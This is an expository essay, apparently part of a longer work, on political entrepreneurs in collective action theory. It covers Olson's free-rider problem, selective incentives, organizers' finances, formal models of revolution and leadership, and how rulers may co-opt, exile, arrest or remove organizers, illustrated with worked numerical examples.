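# Political entrepreneurs: how organizers make collective action possible, and how rulers target them

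## The free-rider problem and why organizers matter

A political entrepreneur, or in everyday terms an organizer, takes on the burden of organizing a group in the hope of gaining money, office, status or the success of the cause itself. Union founders, guerrilla commanders and tenants who go door to door with a petition can all be political entrepreneurs. Economists and political scientists took up the idea in the late 1960s to fill a gap in the theory of collective action, which deals with how people who share an interest come to act on it. Many groups would do nothing without an organizer, so organizers are valuable to the people they lead and of interest to the ruler, meaning whoever holds power and wants to keep the group from acting.

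### Olson's argument

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that we should expect a large group not to act on a common interest, even if every member is rational and agrees about the goal. Until the 1960s, most social scientists had assumed that people with a common interest would tend to pursue it together, much as one person pursues a private interest. The sociologist Pamela Oliver (1993) recalls in *Formal Models of Collective Action* that when a group failed to act, scholars blamed apathy or poor organization, or concluded that the common interest had never existed.

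The free-rider problem arises when a group wants a collective good, which is a benefit, such as a reform or a change of regime, that reaches everyone in the group whether or not they helped to win it. Olson counts a good as collective if no one could feasibly withhold it from some members of the group once others have it. Whether a good is collective therefore depends on the group. A parade is a collective good for people whose windows overlook the route, but a private good for those who have to buy a seat in the stands. A collective good also doesn't have to be good for society. A tariff, for example, benefits every firm in the industry that lobbied for it but costs their customers money.

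Members of a group share in a collective good whether or not they helped win it, so each does best by free riding, which means leaving the effort and expense to others. Olson compared this to a competitive market. All the firms in an industry want a high price, which requires them to hold back output, but each firm gains by selling a little more, so the price falls. A firm that held back alone would lose sales without raising the price. Olson thought strong feeling did not solve the problem either. States can draw on patriotism, a shared language and the value that nearly everyone places on law and order, yet no major modern state has supported itself on voluntary contributions.

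Olson's most telling illustration comes from American labor unions. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 required a union to win a secret ballot, with a majority of everyone eligible to vote, before it could make membership compulsory in a workplace. The law's sponsors apparently expected workers to vote against compulsory membership. In the first four months, unions won all but four of 664 ballots, and more than 90 percent of the employees voted in favor. Yet in the union locals that researchers had studied, fewer than 5 percent of members often turned up to meetings. In one machinists' district that had stopped fining absentees, only 29 percent of members were satisfied with attendance, and members complained about it more than about anything else in the survey. The researchers thought the members were being inconsistent, but Olson thought they were being sensible, because each wanted the others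 to go and would share in whatever the union won without sitting through the meeting. Dull meetings would also explain the low attendance, but not why people who stayed away voted to force themselves to pay dues.

The fines and cheap insurance for union members are both selective incentives, rewards or punishments that depend on whether a person takes part. Olson held that a large group will act only if it has such incentives or is compelled to act. A small group may act without either, because one member may gain enough to pay for the good alone and because people notice when somebody shirks. *The Free Rider Problem* (Cullity 2025, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) quotes David Hume making much the same observation in 1739–40. Hume argued that two neighbors can agree to drain a meadow they share, since each knows the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but that a thousand people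 cannot, because each looks for a way to "lay the whole burden on others".

Olson also used this reasoning to criticize Karl Marx's theory of revolution. He argued that a worker who would be better off under a workers' government still has no reason to risk life and savings to bring it about, since that government would serve all workers, including those who stayed home. Olson therefore thought it natural that small conspiratorial elites had made the revolutions in Marx's name by taking advantage of weak governments. Such an elite is a vanguard, a small group of committed activists who act first and try to bring others along.

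### When a person joins

The economist Gordon Tullock (1971), in *The paradox of revolution*, gave the argument about revolution a formal shape, which Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït (2024), in *Revolutions and rational choice*, set out in simplified form. Someone deciding whether to join a revolt does not know how strong the two sides are. The rebels may be so strong that they win anyway, or so weak that they lose anyway, and in either event one more participant pays the cost of joining and changes nothing. Joining affects the outcome only if the sides are so evenly matched that one person tips the balance. The value of success therefore enters the decision only after we multiply it by the probability of tipping the balance, which in a large movement is tiny. Add a selective incentive, and a person joins if:

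(the rise in the chance of success from one more participant × the value of success to that person) + the selective incentive > the cost of joining

The cost of joining includes time, money, and the risk of injury or punishment. The revolt's overall chance of success is not part of the calculation, so on this account someone sure that it will win has no more reason to join than someone sure that it will lose.

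Suppose that a reform is worth 100 to each of 10,000 tenants, that joining the campaign costs 20, and that each additional participant raises the chance of success by 0.0001. The expected gain from joining is 100 × 0.0001, or 0.01, which is far less than the cost, so nobody joins. Yet if all 10,000 joined, the reform would be certain and every tenant would come out 80 ahead. No one is free riding here, because there is no campaign to ride on, but economists still count this as a free-rider problem because the incentive that leads people to free ride also keeps the campaign from starting.

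Making the reform more valuable hardly helps, because it would have to be worth more than 200,000 to each tenant, two thousand times as much, before a tenant gained by joining. Deprivation likewise raises the value of a successful uprising but not the probability that one person's effort decides the outcome. For this reason, Apolte (2016), in *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Revolution and Dictatorship*, finds no consistent relation between how deprived a population is and how likely it is to force out its government in an uprising, at least if we try to explain uprisings from individual choices.

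A selective incentive changes this calculation directly. If each tenant who joins receives a reward of 25, joining yields 0.01 + 25 − 20, a net gain of 5.01. Any reward above 19.99 would be enough. The timing of the reward also matters. In Tullock's model, the rebels are rewarded only if they win, so they have to discount the promise. If the tenants' campaign had an even chance of success and paid the 25 only after victory, the offer would be worth about 12.50 on the day of joining. That is below 19.99, so everyone would stay home again.

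### How well the condition fits real people

The number of people in the group matters less than Olson suggested. If the example involved only four tenants in one house, each adding a quarter to the chance of success, joining would be worth 25 to each tenant and cost 20, so all four would join without any reward. They would join because each makes a larger difference to the outcome, and group size is only a rough guide to how much difference each member makes. Many reforms cost the same to win however many people benefit, and a larger population is more likely to include a few people with the money or connections to win one by themselves, for instance by lobbying a legislature. Oliver concludes from two decades of formal work that the claim about large groups is either true by definition or wrong as a general rule. It is still true that unconnected, self-interested people will not spontaneously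 make small contributions that have no visible effect, and most of the people a mass movement needs are in that position.

They do contribute more than the condition predicts, though. In a series of experiments that Oliver reviews, Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames found free riding at only about half its possible level, with more of it when subjects believed that their group was large. The cost of participating also matters. *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation* (2026) reports an experiment in which members of small groups could vote on shared rules or abstain. Compared with active voters in the same round, abstainers earned 3.48 monetary units less when voting was free, about the same when a vote cost one unit, and 1.84 more when it cost three. Participants could therefore learn from experience that they earned more by leaving the voting to others, but only where voting was expensive.

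Outside the laboratory, people rarely describe themselves as free riders. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Edward Walsh and Rex Warland questioned residents who had an opinion about restarting the reactor but had not joined any of the groups contesting it. Few said they were letting others do the work. Most criticized the groups or said they had no time or that nobody had asked them to join. We should discount these answers somewhat, since free riding is unflattering to admit. Still, people who said nobody had asked them were complaining that an organizer was missing, which would make little sense if they had already decided that joining could never be worthwhile.

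The selective-incentive condition always holds if every motive counts as a selective incentive. Tullock allowed for the entertainment value of taking part, and Morris Silver, a few years later, for a "psychic income" that ranged from duty to God to a taste for violence. The philosopher Brian Barry had already objected in 1970 that if whatever moves people to support an organization counts as its selective incentive, the theory can explain any turnout afterwards but cannot predict it. His objection is a good one, but it has less force against incentives that an observer can see and value in advance, such as a salary, a plot of land or a fine.

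### Who pays for the reward?

Someone has to fund the reward of 25. A tenant who paid a neighbor 25 to join would raise the chance of success by 0.0001 and so gain 0.01, which is an even worse bargain than joining. Everyone who wants the reform benefits when somebody else funds the rewards, so the funding is itself a collective good with its own free riders. Oliver sees this as an internal flaw in Olson's argument. If collective action were always irrational, selective incentives could not solve the problem, because nobody would provide them. Punishments have the same problem, since a union has to exist before it can fine anyone. Courtois and colleagues call this the first-mover paradox, and they complain that many studies of revolution assume a group of leaders with rewards to hand out without explaining how that group overcame free riding itself.

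Political entrepreneurs are one answer to the free-rider problem. Olson discussed the idea in an appendix to the 1971 edition of his book, where he credited Richard Wagner, Robert Salisbury, and Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, among others, with developing it. On Olson's account, an organizer whom the members of a small group trust (or fear) can save them time by proposing how to divide the costs and guessing who is bluffing when they threaten to walk away. No such bargain will work among 10,000 people, because each would still prefer to let the others contribute. In a group that large, an organizer succeeds mainly by inventing selective incentives. Large groups often have far less than they could get by acting together, and an organizer who closes that gap may be able to keep part of the gain. Some people also like being leaders. For these reasons, Olson thought, there are often plenty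 of would-be organizers, although many of their efforts fail.

An organizer can make the free-rider problem easier to solve because, unlike an ordinary member, they may personally gain enough to justify the outlay. Rewarding participants is only part of the organizer's job. *Similarity of Information in Games* (2026) points out that protesters want to coordinate as well as free-ride. Some will turn out without payment once they expect enough others to do so.

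### What a ruler can do about it

A ruler can change the same calculation by punishing people who join. Econlib, an online economics library, emphasizes in its account of Tullock's work that the benefits of a revolution are spread over everyone, while punishment can fall on individual participants. But punishing everyone who joins takes many police and may make people angrier. In a model by the economist John Roemer that Courtois and colleagues summarize, a tsar facing a revolutionary named Lenin never sets the heaviest penalties available. This result follows almost directly from Roemer's assumption that harsher penalties make revolution more likely, so it is not evidence about actual tsars.

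Targeting the organizer can take a ruler much less effort. If the person funding the tenants' rewards disappears and nobody else pays, each tenant's net payoff drops from 5.01 to minus 19.99 without the ruler having to threaten any of them.

Rulers have four main ways of targeting organizers. Co-optation means giving an organizer office, money or policy concessions in exchange for ending or softening opposition. Exile puts a border between the organizer and the people they were organizing. Arrest removes the organizer for as long as the ruler chooses to hold them. Killing is the only response the ruler cannot reverse. Researchers use the term "decapitation" for killing or capturing the leader of an armed group.

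Leadership removal, whether by exile, arrest or killing, can fail. The repression may cause backlash, bringing out people who would otherwise have stayed at home. Or the movement may already have someone able to do the lost leader's work, and this succession leaves the ruler facing a new organizer with the same followers.

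## How an organizer covers the costs and rewards those who join

The tenants in the earlier example will campaign if somebody gives each participant 25. That person also has to rent a room, print leaflets and give up paid work, with no assurance of winning. A theory that relies on such an organizer has to explain what the organizer gains. Economists and political scientists gave several answers between 1966 and 1979. The differences also matter to rulers, because an organizer who wants a salary is open to different pressures from one who wants to govern.

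### What the organizer wants in return

Wagner (1966), in *Pressure groups and political entrepreneurs*, agreed with Olson that large groups tend not to form unless they offer members some separate service, but thought Olson had neglected the institutions through which people deal with one another. In a democracy, a politician who wants votes has a reason to propose laws that help consumers or farm laborers, even if they have no lobby. Wagner's entrepreneur works for votes and office, and the group contributes only its votes. Olson agreed, but replied that special-interest legislation shows how much more a group gets when it is organized. Wagner's mechanism also depends on competitive elections, so it does little for people whose ruler does not hold them.

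In Robert Salisbury's 1969 exchange theory, the entrepreneur leads the group itself. *New Wave Exchange Theory* (Johnson 2000) describes the organizer as offering people a bundle of benefits in exchange for joining. The benefits can be material (such as insurance), "solidary" (the pleasure of belonging) or "expressive" (the satisfaction of taking a public stand). Material benefits attract people most strongly but cost the most to provide, while expressive benefits are cheap but soon wear off. The organizer lives on what remains after providing the benefits, usually through a paid job running the group, and the group declines when either side stops gaining from the exchange. Sabatier notes that Salisbury followed Olson in treating material self-interest as the organizer's main motive, whereas most later scholars gave political beliefs more weight.

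*Political Leadership and Collective Goods* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Young, 1971) treats the organizer as someone who seeks profit, in a broad sense. A leader supplies a collective good, such as defense or clean air, when they can collect more from others than the good costs to provide. The leader may collect taxes, donations or protection money, so the theory covers governments as well as the rebels who want to replace them. The profit can be very large. *The Profit-maximizing Non-profit* (Glazer, 2014) models an organization that solicits donations for a public good and keeps whatever it does not spend. In one equilibrium, many people give and the organization keeps every contribution except one donor's. That case is extreme, but it gives potential members good reason to ask how their money is spent.

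Samuel Popkin addressed this question of trust in *The Rational Peasant* (1979), which compared the Catholic Church, the Cao Dai and Hoa Hao religious movements, and the Communists in rural Vietnam. Popkin argued that organizers did best when they began with local projects that brought quick benefits, such as helping villagers in disputes with landlords and officials. In a small project, each villager's contribution makes a visible difference, so the first term of the joining condition is no longer close to zero. An early success also gave villagers evidence that the organizer was competent and would not steal the funds, and it could leave resources for larger aims. Popkin's organizers wanted converts, territory or a revolution more than a salary, but they still had to give villagers something before those goals were reached.

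### The organizer's accounts

We can put these gains and outlays into a single account. An organizer who weighs them coolly goes ahead if the surplus is positive:

surplus = (chance of success × spoils) + dues and patrons' money − rewards paid − fixed organizing costs

The spoils are whatever the organizer personally gains from victory, whether that is an office, an income or the success of a cause they value. They need not be money, and some union leaders have accepted lower pay than they could have had. Patrons are people or institutions that fund the group without being ordinary members. Fixed costs are the same whether ten people join or a thousand.

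Suppose the organizer recruits 500 of the 10,000 tenants at 25 each, which comes to 12,500, and spends another 2,000 on the room, the leaflets and lost wages. Dues and patrons bring in 4,500. The reform would create a tenants' board with the organizer as its paid chair, a post worth 60,000 to them, and the campaign has a 0.2 chance of winning. (At 0.0001 each, 500 tenants acting separately would have only a 0.05 chance. The organizer's planning supplies the rest.) The surplus is then:

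(0.2 × 60,000) + 4,500 − 12,500 − 2,000 = 2,000

The organizer goes ahead, but will probably lose money. By the time the outcome is clear, they have spent 14,500 and taken in 4,500. They have a four-in-five chance of losing the 10,000 difference and a one-in-five chance of ending up 50,000 ahead. Few tenants could raise 10,000, and fewer still would risk it for an expected gain of 2,000. People who take on this work probably have savings, a backer, unusual confidence in their chances or a strong attachment to the cause.

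A ruler can target every term in the organizer's account. The table shows how much each term would have to change, with the others held constant, to leave the organizer just breaking even.

| Term | How a ruler can change it | Starting value | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | Exile the organizer, who then has to direct the campaign from abroad | 0.2 | about 0.167 |
| Spoils | Abolish the office the organizer hopes to hold, or strip it of power | 60,000 | 50,000 |
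| Dues and patrons' money | Freeze bank accounts or ban foreign donations | 4,500 | 2,500 |
| Reward per participant | Punish people who join, so that they require more to take part | 25 | 29 |
| Fixed organizing costs | Close meeting places and newspapers, or tap telephones | 2,000 | 4,000 |

Arrest and killing lower the chance of success by stopping the organizer's work. The threat of either also adds a personal cost that the account has left out. If the organizer sees a one-in-ten chance of a prison term that they would pay 30,000 to avoid, the expected cost is 3,000, which is more than the whole surplus. Anyone thinking of replacing an organizer who has disappeared has to deduct the same kind of cost, and their risk is probably higher. A ruler who co-opts the organizer leaves all these terms unchanged and offers something better than the surplus, at a price that also depends on factors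 outside this account.

### Where the money comes from

In the United States, lobbying groups appear to depend on patrons more than on dues. *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America* (Walker 1983) draws on usable answers from 564 membership associations with an interest in national policy, surveyed in 1980 and 1981. Earlier research had concentrated on how leaders attract and hold members, but Walker concluded that the creation and survival of groups depended even more on how well leaders raised money from outside the membership. He took his sample from a directory of groups in Washington, so the survey doesn't show how many organizers found a patron and failed anyway. He also left out labor unions, because membership in them is not entirely voluntary. Still, the finding helps to explain why a ruler might go after donors before members.

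An organizer who lives on dues has to recruit constantly. In Johnson's example, a group charges each member $20 a year and spends $13 of it on running costs and benefits, which leaves $7 per member for 14 letters to prospective members at 50 cents each. If 72 percent of members renew, the group has to replace the other 28 percent each year, so 2 percent of the people it writes to must join. If fewer do, the membership shrinks, which leaves less money for letters and shrinks it further. New members are also the least likely to renew, so a group that has just grown quickly is in a weaker position than one of the same size with longer-standing members.

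Some American farm organizations got a steadier income by affiliating with businesses. Olson describes cooperatives linked to the Farmers Union that subtracted a farmer's union dues from the dividend they owed him. They typically also put 5 percent of their earnings into an "Educational Fund" that paid for lobbying and organizing. The National Farmers Organization, a newer rival, tried to do without such businesses and advertised that it "insures your income instead of your car". It had great trouble attracting members, and its attempts to raise prices by withholding produce from the market failed. Olson wrote that if it ever succeeded without violence or other selective incentives, that would tend to refute his theory.

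An organizer can also punish people who stay away instead of rewarding those who join. Oliver (1980), in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action*, showed that the cheaper method depends on how many people the group needs, because the organizer rewards only those who cooperate and punishes only those who do not. Suppose there are 10,000 tenants, and rewarding or punishing each one costs 25. For a petition that needs 500 tenants, rewards would cost 12,500, while punishing the other 9,500 would cost 237,500. For a rent strike that needs 9,500 tenants, rewards would cost 237,500, while punishing the other 500 would cost 12,500. Oliver therefore expects charities and lobbies to rely on rewards, and strikes to rely on threats.

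Rewards and threats each affect what kind of movement results. An organizer who pays by the head would rather find one person to do a large job than ten to do small ones, so rewards tend to produce a small elite of activists. Entertainment at a rally is an exception, since a famous singer costs the same however many people come. Threats use almost no resources when everyone complies, but they anger the people whose cooperation the group needs. A punished member may defect again at the first opportunity, and the others will suspect this. Oliver concludes that needing nearly everyone to take part is likely to produce violence inside a movement, and that we should not blame this violence on uncontrolled personalities.

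### Starting cooperation and supervising it

People who deal with one another repeatedly can sometimes cooperate without a leader, since anyone who shirks today may lose the others' help tomorrow. But repetition can also keep a group inactive, because members have little reason to go first if no one has cooperated so far. In *Cooperation by Design*, Bianco and Bates (1990) emphasize that repetition has a limited effect, and find that leaders matter more for starting cooperation than for sustaining it. If they are right, a ruler gains more by removing an organizer in the first weeks of a campaign than after its members have learned to rely on one another.

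Bianco and Bates trace a leader's ability to start or sustain cooperation to two features of the organization, the leader's capabilities and the leader's reward structure. Capabilities are what the leader knows and can do. The reward structure is how the leader's own payoff varies with what happens. Suppose the tenants' organizer can see only how many leaflets reached the neighborhood, not which volunteers threw theirs away. The organizer then has to pay everyone or no one. An organizer who can check each street can pay only the volunteers who did the work. Checking is tedious, though, and an organizer on a flat salary has no financial reason to do it, while one whose income depends on winning does.

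Hooper, Kaplan and Boone (2010), in *A theory of leadership in human cooperative groups*, worked out when members themselves would choose to pay for supervision. In each round of their game, each member of a group of n can contribute, at a cost c, to produce a benefit b that all n members share equally. A member gains by contributing only if b/n is greater than c. In the baseline case b is 2 and c is 1, so in a group of three a contributor gives up 1 and gets back only 0.67.

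Members could watch one another and punish shirkers. In the baseline case, checking on one person costs 0.05 per round. If all 20 members of a group check on one another, the checking costs 19 per round, out of a total gain of 20. Each member can save 0.95 by contributing but leaving the checking to the others, which is often called second-order free riding. In this evolutionary model, strategies with higher payoffs become more common, so checking becomes rarer and shirkers return. Some checking survives in small groups, but as groups get larger it falls toward zero and cooperation collapses.

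A single supervisor can check on all 20 members for 1 per round and take a share of the benefits as a fee. If everyone contributes and pays willingly, the supervisor does better than people in a group of shirkers as long as the fee is above 2.5 percent, and the members do better as long as it is below 50 percent. Competition decides where in that range the fee settles. If plenty of people would take the job and the members can choose the cheapest, the fee falls until the supervisor earns the same as everyone else:

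fee = (b − c + n × cost of checking one member) / (b × (n + 1))

For 20 members this comes to about 4.8 percent, and everyone earns about 0.90 per round. A supervisor the members could not replace might charge nearly 50 percent, and they would still prefer that to no cooperation.

Hooper and colleagues find a similar pattern among whalers. In Lamalera, Indonesia, managers oversee sperm whale hunts by crews of eight to twelve men, but the same community fishes with nets or hook and line without managers. The Inuit of northern Alaska hunted bowhead whales under a crew chief, who also managed the sharing of the catch. Leadership was much weaker among the Mackenzie Inuit, who drove smaller beluga whales into the shallows from one-man kayaks and kept whatever they speared themselves. War also seems to encourage leadership. In a standard sample of the world's societies, 81 percent of foraging peoples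 and 90 percent of those living by horticulture or shifting cultivation had formal or informal leaders in battle. These comparisons fit the model, but Hooper and colleagues caution that hierarchy may also grow with conflict because strong people impose themselves on weak ones.

Whalers can give their crew chief a share of each catch, but a campaign for reform like the tenants' produces nothing to share until it wins, and then it produces a collective good that no one can divide. The organizer therefore needs another source of income. This is why dues, patrons and spoils are so prominent in the accounts, and why Popkin's advice to start with small local gains makes financial sense.

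### The free-rider problem one level up

A person can sensibly refuse to join a campaign yet pay others to join, because the two decisions have separate costs and benefits. This point, from Oliver's 1980 article, is a reply to the concern that the organizer has only moved the free-rider problem, since rewarding participants is itself a collective good. Suppose the reform is worth 75,000 to a shopkeeper in the tenants' neighborhood. Joining would cost the shopkeeper 20 and raise the chance of success by 0.0001, for an expected benefit of 7.50. Paying for the whole campaign would cost 14,500 and raise the chance by 0.2, for an expected benefit of 15,000. Once the shopkeeper pays, joining becomes worthwhile for the 500 tenants too.

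Most groups do not have a member with so much at stake, so the spoils have to motivate the organizer. Every tenant benefits from the reform, but only the organizer gets to chair the tenants' board. Some of the money can also come from further up a chain of incentives. Oliver points to workplace charity drives, in which organizers reward business leaders with luncheons and newspaper notices, and the leaders use their power over working conditions and promotions to make employees give. Such a chain still has to start with somebody who has a private reason to pay or cares enough about the cause to pay without one.

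The weak point in this reply is that the organizer must actually receive the spoils. If a better-known politician can step in just before victory and take the chair, the 60,000 becomes one more benefit that others can enjoy from the organizer's work. We should therefore expect organizers to guard their control of membership lists, funds and appointments, sometimes in ways that harm the movement. For the same reason, the theory explains organizers best where a movement has offices to fill, and less well where many people could claim credit for the victory.

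### Will the organizer keep the promise?

The tenants' organizer pays participants in advance, but many rebels can offer only a share of the spoils. With a 0.2 chance of winning, a reward payable on victory has to be 125 to be worth 25 when someone joins. For 500 participants that comes to 62,500, so the victorious organizer would owe more than the value of the office. The organizer would be strongly tempted not to pay, and people who foresee this will not join.

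Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, analyzes the problem in a model of leaders who fight for an island that yields a steady income. New challengers keep arriving, and a leader needs captains to defeat each one. A captain will fight only if the promised income is at least:

cost of fighting × (discount rate + rate at which challengers arrive) / chance of winning

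Halving the chance of winning doubles the income the captain requires. A ruler can therefore weaken organizers who pay in promises by making victory look less likely, which both shrinks the expected spoils and leads each supporter to demand a larger share of them.

In Myerson's model, leaders become more trustworthy when their supporters can talk to one another. A leader who deals with each captain separately can cheat one and lose only that captain's support, so after a victory he may want to stop paying some of them. Captains foresee this, so he can credibly recruit only a limited number. If the captains meet regularly in what Myerson calls a court, a complaint from one can destroy the trust of all, and the leader would face the next challenger alone. A leader can therefore recruit more supporters if he first lets them meet, even though this enables them to bring him down by abandoning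 him together.

Myerson's solution depends on the leader needing the same people again. A rebel who takes the capital and expects a counterattack has good reason to pay his captains, but a tenants' organizer who wins one reform and moves to a comfortable office has much less. The solution also works better for a few dozen lieutenants who know one another than for a crowd of participants who never meet. Promises of spoils are probably most useful for recruiting the people who help run a movement, while ordinary members need an immediate benefit or a reason to join other than payment.

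### Recruits who come only for the pay

Payment can also attract the wrong people. Lichbach (1994), in *What Makes Rational Peasants Revolutionary?*, presents evidence of selective incentives in everyday peasant resistance, unorganized rural unrest and organized rebellion, but concludes that they are counterproductive on their own and work when ideology supplements them. In one of his examples, rioters can either burn tax records, which benefits every taxpayer in the district, or loot and keep what they take. Lichbach reasons that if private gain were the only motive, we should expect more looting and fewer fires.

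Lichbach also treats selective incentives as a market in which the authorities compete with the rebels. A movement that relies only on payment is very vulnerable to this competition, because a tenant who joins for 25 gains only 5.01 after the cost of joining. The organizer had to offer the 500 recruits 12,500 in all, but a ruler who knew their names could keep them at home for 6 each, or 3,000 in all. Without the names, the ruler might have to pay all 10,000 tenants, for a total of 60,000. An organizer who relies on payment therefore benefits a good deal from keeping membership secret.

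Commitment to the cause makes recruits harder for the ruler to buy off. A tenant who valued taking part at 40 would join without any payment, and the ruler would have to offer more than 20 to keep that tenant at home. Weaker commitment still saves the organizer money. Oliver suggests that ideology and selective incentives can partly replace each other, so a movement with a strong ideology needs fewer rewards. If taking part is worth 15 to each of the 500 tenants, a reward of 10 is as effective as a reward of 25 would be without that commitment. The total cost of rewards falls from 12,500 to 5,000, and the organizer's surplus rises from 2,000 to 9,500.

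Counting ideology among the costs and benefits in this way answers Lichbach's objection only if we can measure people's commitment before they act. Otherwise, Barry's objection to psychic income also applies. Olson himself was wary of stretching his theory to fit every motive. He admitted that it did little to explain committed people who keep working for causes they know are lost, and thought psychology might explain them better than economics.

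## How organizers change what people expect of one another

A tenant who would stay out of a hopeless campaign may join one that looks likely to win. Tullock's joining condition leaves out the overall chance of success, but that chance matters if some benefits, such as pride or standing among the neighbors, go only to people who took part in a victory. Suppose these benefits are worth 50 to each tenant and joining costs 20. A tenant will then join if they put the campaign's chance of success above 0.4. If all 10,000 tenants put it at 0.3, they stay home and the campaign fails, but if they all put it at 0.5, they turn out and the campaign will probably win. An organizer who can raise their estimate from 0.3 to 0.5 gets them all to turn out without paying anyone.

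Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning nobody would gain by being the only one to change what they do. An organizer might move people from one to the other by creating a focal point, such as a date and a place that lead everyone to expect everyone else to come. But anyone can name a date, and most such calls fail, so we still need to know why people would believe the organizer.

### What people learn from a vanguard's violence

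A successful guerrilla attack can do more than a speech to convince people that their neighbors support the rebels. Guerrillas depend on the people around them for hiding places, information, recruits and supplies, so they would struggle to keep fighting where most people wanted to turn them in. Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs*, based a model of revolution on this observation. In one example, a supporter of the IRA, the Irish republican armed group, hesitates to join a mass action because few others may come and the government may retaliate. After a run of unexpectedly successful IRA attacks, the supporter concludes that the neighbors must be helping the group, and decides to go.

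The model begins with each person learning how much they themselves dislike the government. Their discontent is the sum of a national level, which nobody can observe, and a personal difference from it. The vanguard then decides how much effort to put into violence, knowing no more about the national mood than anyone else does. Everyone sees the result:

violence = the vanguard's effort + national discontent + luck

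People then decide whether to join a revolt, and the government falls if the share who join reaches a threshold that everyone knows. Some of the benefit of a new government goes only to those who joined. A person therefore joins if:

chance that the government falls × share of the benefit reserved for participants × value of its fall to that person ≥ cost of joining

Angrier people have two reasons to join. They value the government's fall more, and they take their own anger as a clue to how others feel, so they expect a larger revolt. Suppose everyone starts by believing that national discontent is about 1, and that national discontent, personal differences and luck all vary equally. Someone whose own discontent is 2 will estimate the national level at 1.5, halfway between that starting belief and their own discontent.

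The person also uses the level of violence to estimate national discontent, subtracting the effort they think the vanguard made and treating the remainder as a rough measure. In this example, they give the remainder a weight of one-third and their earlier estimate two-thirds. A remainder of 3 would raise the estimate from 1.5 to 2, while a remainder of 0 would lower it to 1. The person likes the government no less than before, but now expects a different number of others to join.

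The model has two equilibria. In one, people expect that nobody will join, whatever the vanguard does, so nobody joins and the vanguard has no reason to make more than the minimum effort. In the other, everyone whose discontent is above some cutoff joins, unless the violence is too weak to sustain any cutoff. The vanguard makes an effort in this equilibrium because unexpectedly high violence lowers the cutoff, so more people join.

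The cutoff is the level of anger at which the gain from joining equals the cost. When the cutoff is higher, the least angry person who joins is angrier, so they gain more from victory and are more confident that others are angry too. But fewer people join, which makes victory less likely. As the cutoff rises, this person's gain from joining therefore rises at first and then falls, and it usually equals the cost of joining either at two cutoffs or at none. Bueno de Mesquita sets aside the higher of the two because it is unstable. If slightly too many people joined, others would follow until the revolt reached the size that goes with the lower cutoff.

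Turnout can change very abruptly. Keep the same starting beliefs, let each source of variation have a standard deviation of 1, and suppose that national discontent really is 1. Joining costs 1, all the benefits go to participants, and the government falls if 30 percent of the people revolt. The formulas then give these results for the equilibrium in which people are willing to act:

| Violence compared with what people expected | Share who join | Does the government fall? |
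|---|---|---|
| As expected, or lower | 0 percent | No |
| 0.2 higher | 34 percent | Yes |
| 1 higher | 46 percent | Yes |
| 2 higher | 49 percent | Yes |

The population and its grievances are the same in every row. A little luck for the vanguard takes the country from quiet to a third of its people in revolt, which may be why some revolutions look spontaneous. With a higher threshold, the same jump in participation would have produced a failed uprising. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that Russians were willing to revolt in both 1905 and 1917, but that by 1917 the First World War had weakened the state's ability to punish and withstand them.

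### When a vanguard makes no difference

A vanguard achieves nothing if people expect one another to stay home regardless. Even if they are willing to act, it makes no difference on average. People allow for the effort they expect, so they learn nothing about national discontent from it. Good and bad luck are equally likely, and a disappointing campaign discourages people just as an impressive one encourages them. The vanguard still has to keep working, because if it secretly made less effort, people would mistake the resulting lull for a sign that the country was content. It would do better to commit itself publicly to a minimal effort, but it has no way to do so.

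This result applies only to violence as a source of information. Bueno de Mesquita also considers attacks that weaken the government directly, which make revolution more likely even if everyone expected them. Selective incentives could help for the same reason. The result also depends on people guessing correctly how hard the vanguard is trying. If a foreign government secretly supplied the vanguard with weapons, people could mistake the resulting violence for a sign of their neighbors' support.

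The model also implies that vanguards and revolutions would occur together whether or not vanguards help. A vanguard makes a serious effort only in countries where people are already willing to respond, and those countries would be more likely to have a revolution even without it. Russell Hardin described the 1989 protests against Nicolae Ceaușescu in Romania as tipping events that coordinated the mass of people. The model cannot show that he was wrong, because Bueno de Mesquita assumed away focal points to study information separately. But it does show that a correlation between active vanguards and mass revolt is weak evidence for focal points, or for any other account of what vanguards contribute.

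### How leaders reward effort

People can support a movement to different degrees, from painting slogans to marching to taking up arms, so a leader has to decide how much to ask of them. In *Inspiring Regime Change*, Morris and Shadmehr (2019) study a leader who can offer only psychological rewards, such as honor or a sense of having helped make history. People enjoy these rewards only if the movement wins. Unlike money, the rewards do not run out, since a leader can honor 500 people as easily as five. But any leader can make people care only up to a limit, which the model uses as its measure of charisma.

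Some people are more optimistic about victory than others, and the leader can't tell which ones. If the leader praises everyone equally, they all do the minimum. If the leader asks for more, the optimists do more but the pessimists drop out. Suppose the largest reward the leader can inspire is worth 100 to a volunteer, and each hour of work subtracts 10 from that. Someone who puts the chance of victory at 0.5 will give up to five hours for the reward. The model implies that when the government is only just strong enough to survive, people's estimates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the leader then asks for two hours, 80 percent of people agree and the average contribution is 1.6 hours. The average is the same for a request of eight hours, because only 20 percent agree. The best request is five hours, which half the people accept, for an average of 2.5.

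If each extra hour is harder on a volunteer than the one before, the leader does better with graded rewards. Everyone in the more optimistic half of the population then makes the same maximum effort. Less optimistic people work part-time, and the most pessimistic do nothing if even a small effort is a noticeable burden. Morris and Shadmehr compare the group making the maximum effort to the vanguard that Lenin called for in *What Is to Be Done?* In their model, such a group emerges however charismatic the leader is. The exact one-half figure comes from the model's even spread of estimates, so we shouldn't expect it in real movements.

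Morris and Shadmehr begin with George Washington's appeal to his troops in December 1776, when their enlistments were about to expire. Officers had already failed to persuade the men to stay, but many agreed after Washington spoke to them about their homes and the cause of liberty. A theory of inspiration is harder to test than a theory of wages because nobody can observe how much more honorable the speech made another month of service seem, or what the men would have done without it.

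### Why leaders need committed followers

A leader's message has more influence if some people will act on it whatever happens. *The Leader as Catalyst* (Majumdar and Mukand, 2010) distinguishes committed followers, who have prepared in advance, from contingent supporters, who join only if the movement looks strong enough. Preparation might mean military training or giving up another job. In the model, it gives a person some chance of being able to take part later without further sacrifice.

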